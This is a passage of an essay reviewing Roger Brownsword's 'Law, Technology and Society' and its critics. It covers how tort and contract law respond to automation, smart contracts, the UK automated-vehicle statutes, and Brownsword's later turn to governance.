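Tort law has a similar history. Its central idea was that people should pay for harm they cause through their fault, which worked tolerably well when most accidents involved neighbours, animals and carts. The French scholars Geneviève Viney and Anne Guégan-Lécuyer, whom Brownsword quotes, say that a system that seemed normal in a small-scale farming society proved unsuitable by the end of the nineteenth century. Someone hurt by a complicated machine might be unable to show that any particular person had been careless. Lawyers responded by developing stricter forms of liability, under which victims did not have to prove fault, and by making employers liable for their workers' wrongs.

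Some new industries, however, received immunities, because they might not have survived if they had paid for all the damage they did. In the United States, according to the legal historian Morton Horwitz, farmers' interests had to give way to the expected benefits of the railways. Industrialisation thus made it easier to sue some defendants and harder to sue others, and in both cases lawyers were asking how much risk society should accept and who should bear it.

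Brownsword expects that question to take over. Product liability, the law on compensating people injured by defective goods, already treats cars and medicines as useful things that will sometimes hurt people, and it assigns the cost in advance. A regulatory-instrumentalist would want to go further with the robot babysitter, settling responsibilities and compensation before any mall used it. The woman could then claim compensation without having to prove that the parents were to blame.

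Such a package would probably pay her sooner than a lawsuit would, but it would also change who decides what is fair. In a lawsuit, the woman is a party and can argue that the mall put profit before her safety. When officials negotiate a package, the manufacturer and the mall are likely to take part, but she does not, because nobody yet knows that she will be the one to fall. Brownsword's requirement that the scheme be "collectively agreed" has to make up for her absence, and whether it does depends largely on whether someone represents future victims.

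Tort is nevertheless the field where Brownsword expects older law to survive fairly well. Lucy reports that in the book its rules either stretch to cover new technology or remain in force alongside technical measures that serve the same purpose (p. 264). This forecast is believable because technological management operates before harm occurs, while tort lawyers deal mostly with what happens afterwards. Better design may reduce accidents, but it cannot compensate the victims of those that still occur.

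### Contract: from agreement to automation

Brownsword makes his boldest claim about contract, and his account again begins with the railways. On the traditional view, two people made a contract when they actually agreed on its terms. That was inconvenient for railway companies, which carried thousands of passengers and wanted to limit their liability.

The leading English case is *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877). Parker left a bag at a station cloakroom and received a ticket with a limit on the company's liability printed on the back. When the company lost the bag, he said he had not read the condition. Lord Justice Mellish thought the jury should consider whether the company had given customers reasonable notice of its terms, and that a customer could be bound without having known of the terms or agreed to them. Lord Justice Bramwell gave even less attention to consent and focused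 on how reasonably the railway had conducted its business.

About a century later, the law needed correcting again, because households were buying cars, televisions and kitchen appliances on standard terms that few people read and nobody could negotiate. A rule that enforced any properly notified term left these consumers unprotected, so legislators restricted freedom of contract.

Brownsword thinks the next change comes from automation. He writes that the traditional principles and doctrines of contract "are being overtaken by the next generation of transactional technologies" (p. 299, quoted by Lucy). This could mean that people will need the doctrines less, or that the doctrines will lead to poor answers when people do need them.

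Smart contracts, programs that carry out a bargain automatically, lend some support to the first reading. Suppose a program pays the seller as soon as the carrier records a delivery. The buyer cannot withhold the money, so the seller need not sue for it, and one common kind of breach has become impossible. But if the box contains the wrong goods, the program has already paid, and the buyer must seek a refund from the seller. In an ordinary sale on credit, the buyer could have refused to pay and left the seller to sue. Automation has moved the burden of suing from the seller to the buyer, who now needs contract law more than before.

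The second reading works better, though only for some transactions. A printer that orders its own ink poses little problem, because its owner saw the terms, or had a fair chance to see them, when setting it up. *Parker* covers this case quite well. Its test never required the two sides to have the same thing in mind, so it is easier to apply to machines than the older idea of agreement.

A program that chooses the seller and accepts the terms itself is a harder case. Its user may have asked only for a cheap flight, and the airline may have left its prices and conditions to software too, so that no human on either side has looked at the bargain. A coherentist would turn to the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another person can bind them. But the disappointed party may be able to sue a human agent who goes beyond their instructions, which is impossible when the agent is a program.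 A judge could decide that users must accept whatever their software does. That rule would be workable, but the judge would be deciding who should bear the risk of software going beyond its instructions, which is how a regulatory-instrumentalist thinks.

Brownsword is more cautious in his article of the same year. He says that lawmakers resisted the disruptive effects of online shopping, and that it is "an open question" whether the law can go on treating automated transactions like traditional ones. He adds that lawyers commonly ask whether judges will recognise smart contracts as equivalent to ordinary contracts, which is a coherentist question. The article's position seems better supported. "Being overtaken" suggests that the doctrines have already weakened everywhere, but the strongest case against them concerns software that bargains with little human involvement.

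Technology might also help the weaker party. The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield, writing about online terms that consumers cannot negotiate, suggested that robots would protect consumers if the courts did not. Brownsword treats this as a good expression of the technocratic mind-set. Such a robot would return some bargaining power to people like Parker, provided it worked for the customer rather than the railway.

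Privacy and data protection law, the subject of the book's last chapter, has changed in a similar way. Regulators first relied on internet users' consent, then found that most people clicked "agree" mechanically. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation now requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, which Brownsword sees as an early sign of the second disruption in practice. He leaves open how far this change will go, and cites the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's doubt that such privacy by design can achieve much against the business and state interests that benefit from collecting data.

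## How reviewers judged the book and how its author developed it

*Law, Technology and Society* has had few dedicated reviews. Lucy, a legal theorist at Durham University, wrote the main one, a 2022 article in the *Modern Law Review* that also covers *Law 3.0*, Brownsword's much shorter book of 2020. Lucy regards Brownsword as the leading jurist of technological management and finds his account of where regulation is heading compelling. Lucy calls the two books, together with the work of Mireille Hildebrandt and Richard Susskind on law's future, "indispensable agenda-setting guides".

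Lucy also finds the account deeply troubling and fears that a dystopia is coming. Part of the pressure towards technological management comes from companies that profit from collecting personal data, and their motives may not be benign. Lucy accepts that Brownsword's duty to protect the commons would stop regulators from using technological management as their default. Lucy therefore seems to fear that the people with the power to redesign daily life will ignore even good limits.

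The second half of Lucy's review is a fictional report from the year 2061. Some countries have followed Brownsword's advice and combine rules with technology under the rule of law. "Throwback" countries have returned to a few simple, general rules. "Techno-jurisdictions" have adopted technological management so completely that they hardly need lawyers, and their few remaining law schools revere Brownsword as a guru, even though these countries did not follow his advice. Legal historians in the first two groups correct his books. The fiction is an entertaining way to criticise the book, but it lets Lucy report as fact some claims that a critic would normally have to argue for.

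### The three versions of law

The historians use the later book's labels, Law 1.0, Law 2.0 and Law 3.0, which correspond closely to the 2019 book's coherentist, regulatory-instrumentalist and technocratic mind-sets. Downey explains in *Roger Brownsword (2020) Law 3.0* (2021) that with Law 2.0, the writing of new rules moves from courts to legislatures and governments. Döker writes in *Roger Brownsword (2024) The Future of Governance* (2025) that Brownsword adapted the numbering from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*.

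Downey describes Law 1.0, Law 2.0 and Law 3.0 as coexisting, although the version numbers suggest that each replaces the one before. A solicitor advising a client today still mostly works in Law 1.0.

### One break or several

Lucy's historians see a single clean break rather than a gradual passage through three stages. The break separates "legalism", meaning Law 1.0 and some related ideas about modern law, from a "regulatory paradigm" that was fully developed by the late 1970s. Under this paradigm, anything people perceive as a problem counts as one, and the only test of a solution is whether it works. The regulator is like a heating engineer mending a boiler. Law schools were slow to notice because they went on teaching Law 1.0, but their graduates met the new outlook in large firms, where lawyers worked alongside accountants and business advisers. Lucy thinks this outlook also explains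 why many lawyers of the period worried that they had become mere technicians for their clients.

This criticism fits *Law 3.0* better than the 2019 book, which describes two disruptions and dates the first to industrialisation. The history of criminal law supports the earlier date, since nineteenth-century courts were already managing risk when they convicted sellers of bad food without proof of intent. If the change began then and was complete only in the 1970s, it is hard to call it a clean break, and the historians disagree about when the new paradigm emerged.

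Even so, there is a good reason to group the last two mind-sets together. An official who asks only what works has no particular reason to prefer a rule to a technical barrier, which helps to explain how easily the discussion after the Gatwick incident moved from wider exclusion zones to geo-fencing. But the grouping obscures the difference that matters most to Brownsword, between measures that people can defy and those they cannot. There may have been two breaks, first in how regulators think and later in what they leave people able to do.

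The historians also argue that purpose-driven law is much older than Brownsword supposes. Lucy, relying on the historian David Lieberman, notes that in 1751 Parliament appointed four select committees to inspect the many acts on trade, highways, felonies and the poor. The jurist William Blackstone complained that the statute book had grown to ten times its former size. Some statutes made no literal sense and others conflicted, because legislators had pursued each goal without considering the overall effect. Brownsword associates the same kind of incoherence with Law 2.0.

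This point does count against the 2019 book. The committees sat before the railways and most of the factories, so industrialisation cannot have created the habit of making law for particular purposes, though it may have made it much more common. The example is also a problem for Lucy, because if eighteenth-century legislators already passed whatever act seemed to serve the goal of the moment, the twentieth-century paradigm was less of a break. The committees' attempt to put the statutes in order was coherentist, which suggests that the two mind-sets have existed side by side for a very long time.

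### Equality before general rules

The historians also complain that Brownsword almost completely missed the value of general rules. Under feudal law, people's rights depended on whether they were barons, knights, serfs or clergy. Modern law gives everyone the same basic rights and judges them by the same standards. Lucy, in *The Death of Law* (2022), gives the example of a motorist who crashes into someone. The motorist cannot escape liability by pleading a divorce, a bout of flu or a bad night's sleep, because the test is only whether the driving was reasonably competent. This can be hard on people who are incapable of driving any better, but the standard is the same whoever is driving.

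In the fictional 2061, governments had put this equality at risk. They passed so many statutes that lawyers needed artificial intelligence to know the law, and then tried to solve the problem with software that gave each person directives tailored to their circumstances. Lucy takes this idea from a 2016 proposal by the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett. The directives proved unreliable, and protesters called the system "Feudalism 2.0".

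Not all technological management threatens equality in this way. A satellite fence stops the club captain's cart as surely as a joy-rider's, and more evenly than any court could. The objection applies to designs that sort people, such as the entrance controls of Brownsword's fully managed shop. Much of his concern about profiling, in his work with Beyleveld, is for the honest people it wrongly excludes, and a more accurate profile would largely address that concern. Lucy's objection would remain, because the shop would still treat different sorts of people differently instead of applying one rule to all its customers.

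Brownsword's scheme allows for equality. A community can make it a constitutive value, and Gewirth's argument, on which Beyleveld and Brownsword rely, gives every agent the same rights. But none of the eight conditions in the 2019 article requires a design to treat people alike, although generality was one of Fuller's requirements for rules. A ninth condition could probably repair this omission.

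Lucy is less hopeful outside the fiction. *The Death of Law* predicts that this way of judging people will die out before 2061, whereas the historians in the review find it still well established.

### Who should make the law for driverless cars

The historians' last criticism is that Brownsword underrates what courts can do with old doctrine. On page 248 of the 2019 book, quoting the tort scholar Jonathan Morgan, he prefers regulators to settle liability for autonomous vehicles openly, "after suitable democratic discussion", rather than leave it to litigation. Lucy imagines judges in the throwback countries settling the question instead. They begin by comparing driverless cars to animals, and over a decade or so they develop a general principle of no-fault liability. They justify it with the legal philosopher Tony Honoré's idea that people who take risks in the hope of some benefit must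 take responsibility for the outcome. Courts in the countries that followed Brownsword wait two decades for legislators to act, then give up and copy the throwback rule.

In Britain, legislators acted before judges did. Parliament passed the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* some months before Brownsword's book came out, and the Act's main liability provisions came into force in April 2021. They make the insurer liable when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. If the vehicle has no insurance, the owner is normally liable. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. This is much the same rule that Lucy's judges took a decade to work out. So far the British experience supports Brownsword's choice of institution, but it also suggests that he and Lucy may disagree little about what the law should be.

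Courts still have much to decide. They can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly to blame. HSF Kramer's *green light for new automated and electric vehicles act* (2018), a law firm's note, points out that an insurer who has paid the victim may claim against anyone else liable under the existing common law and the law on defective products. If faulty software caused the crash, a judge may have to use doctrines that predate the software to decide whether the manufacturer is to blame. Under the Act, the companies argue that question and the victim does not have to. As Parliament first wrote it, the Act covered only vehicles that the Secretary of State had listed, so anyone hit by an unlisted car would have had to rely on ordinary tort law.

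A second statute, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, covers which vehicles may drive themselves and who is responsible for them. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. The government's target for putting the whole Act into effect is 2027, according to Maílis Carrilho's September 2026 summary for the website Net Zero Compare. That would be nine years after the first statute. Lucy's doubts about how fast legislatures act therefore have some basis, even though British judges never had to act alone.

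In *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, Brownsword (2025) still leaves transitions of this kind to politicians, but expects judges to become involved again when people claim that the new regulation violates their fundamental rights.

### Whether people will still need rules

In *La norma non può morire* ("The norm cannot die"), Romeo (2024), a legal philosopher at Catanzaro in Italy, disputes another part of Brownsword's forecast, that Hart's distinction between accepting a rule and observing a regularity would lose its relevance where design controls conduct. Romeo imagines a car that cuts out because a sensor has detected alcohol on the driver's breath. A driver who does not know the rule behind the sensor cannot tell how to get the car moving again, how to avoid the same trouble next time, or whether the car has broken down. Romeo concludes that people need the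 rule to make sense of the design, because "this is impossible" still means "this is impossible because it is forbidden".

The example is weaker than it seems. Drivers could learn from experience that the car stops after a few drinks and starts again the next morning, just as Hart's ignorant observer learned to predict the traffic. Even drivers who know the rule may not accept it, and Hart had acceptance in mind. A passenger in a driverless car may need no explanation. Romeo argues more persuasively that people must recognise the decision behind a design before they can challenge it. Brownsword could agree, since his five steps begin with a regulator's view about what people ought to do, and he wants the public to be able to debate it.

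Romeo's other argument sets a firmer limit on the forecast. Some rules make new things possible, such as marrying, leaving a will or founding a company, rather than restricting what people could already do. Philosophers call these constitutive rules, and no lock or sensor can replace them. Romeo anticipates the reply that technological management mainly concerns prohibitions, and points out that many prohibitions also depend on constitutive rules. The fence at the golf club, for example, protects the club's carts from thieves, but the carts belong to the club only because of property law. This leaves law with a large permanent role, but it does not refute Brownsword, who forecast that the domain of law would shrink by 2061, not that law would disappear.

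Both men worry about civil disobedience. Romeo uses the example of Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus. On a bus under technological management, a sensor could have kept her from occupying the seat at all. Romeo reports that Brownsword's remedy is to let citizens raise moral objections before regulators authorise a measure. This would help people who have a voice at that stage much more than people in Parks's position, who had to break a rule in public because the people making the rules would not listen.

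### From technological management to governance

In 2020 Brownsword condensed the book into a five-point programme for the Italian journal *Notizie di Politeia*. Four points restate Parts One and Two: the wider regulatory environment, the ranked responsibilities, and the reworked ideals of the rule of law and coherence. The ranking comes with a "triple licence" for applying technology, which presumably means a measure must satisfy all three responsibilities. The fifth point, a review of the national and international institutions that deal with new technologies, extends his interest in a standing body beyond Britain.

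Brownsword's later books start from "governance", of which law is only one kind. In *Technology, Governance and Respect for the Law* (2023), he asks why people should respect the law simply because it is the law, and answers that only law committed to protecting the commons clearly deserves it. In *Technology, Humans, and Discontent with the Law* (2024), he weighs the failings of law against the promise of better governance by technology. *The Future of Governance* (2024) presents the approach to new students. *Law, Technology and Governance* (2025) extends the approach to regulation, ethics and technology. It went on sale that September, although Routledge gives its copyright year as 2026.

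The change of starting point makes some old disputes less important. Brownsword no longer has to argue about whether code is law, because code and law are both ways of governing. The change also bears on a question Michael Guihot raised in *Coherence in Technology Law* (2019), which is more about what holds technology law together as a subject than about consistent doctrine. Tranter (2021), in *Penny Crofts and Honni van Rijswijk (2021) Technology*, quotes Guihot's answer, that the subject is an approach connecting technologies, their applications and the regulatory responses to them. Brownsword suggests that coherence may be easier to find if scholars begin with the human need for governance.

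His forecast has also become more cautious. In the 2025 article, Brownsword guesses that the tension between governing by rules and governing by technology will never be finally settled. He adds that technological management may be much harder to introduce offline than online, which is a notable concession because his best-known examples (golf carts, cars and shops) are offline. He also expects the EU's restriction on fully automated decisions to hold for some time, after bad experiences with automated government in the Netherlands and Australia.

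Brownsword now calls the commons "foundational conditions" and gives courts a larger role in protecting them. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the right to private life by failing to act adequately on climate change. Brownsword thinks the judges should have said openly that this right depends on deeper conditions that every community needs. He argues that any court may hear a question about those conditions, and may have to decide it if no better forum exists.

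He lists the conditions as respect for the planet's limits, peaceful coexistence and a setting that supports human agency. In the 2019 book, the conditions for moral agency were a separate part of the commons. They are no longer listed separately, although Brownsword still mentions the fear that technological solutions will push moral reasoning to the margins of community life.
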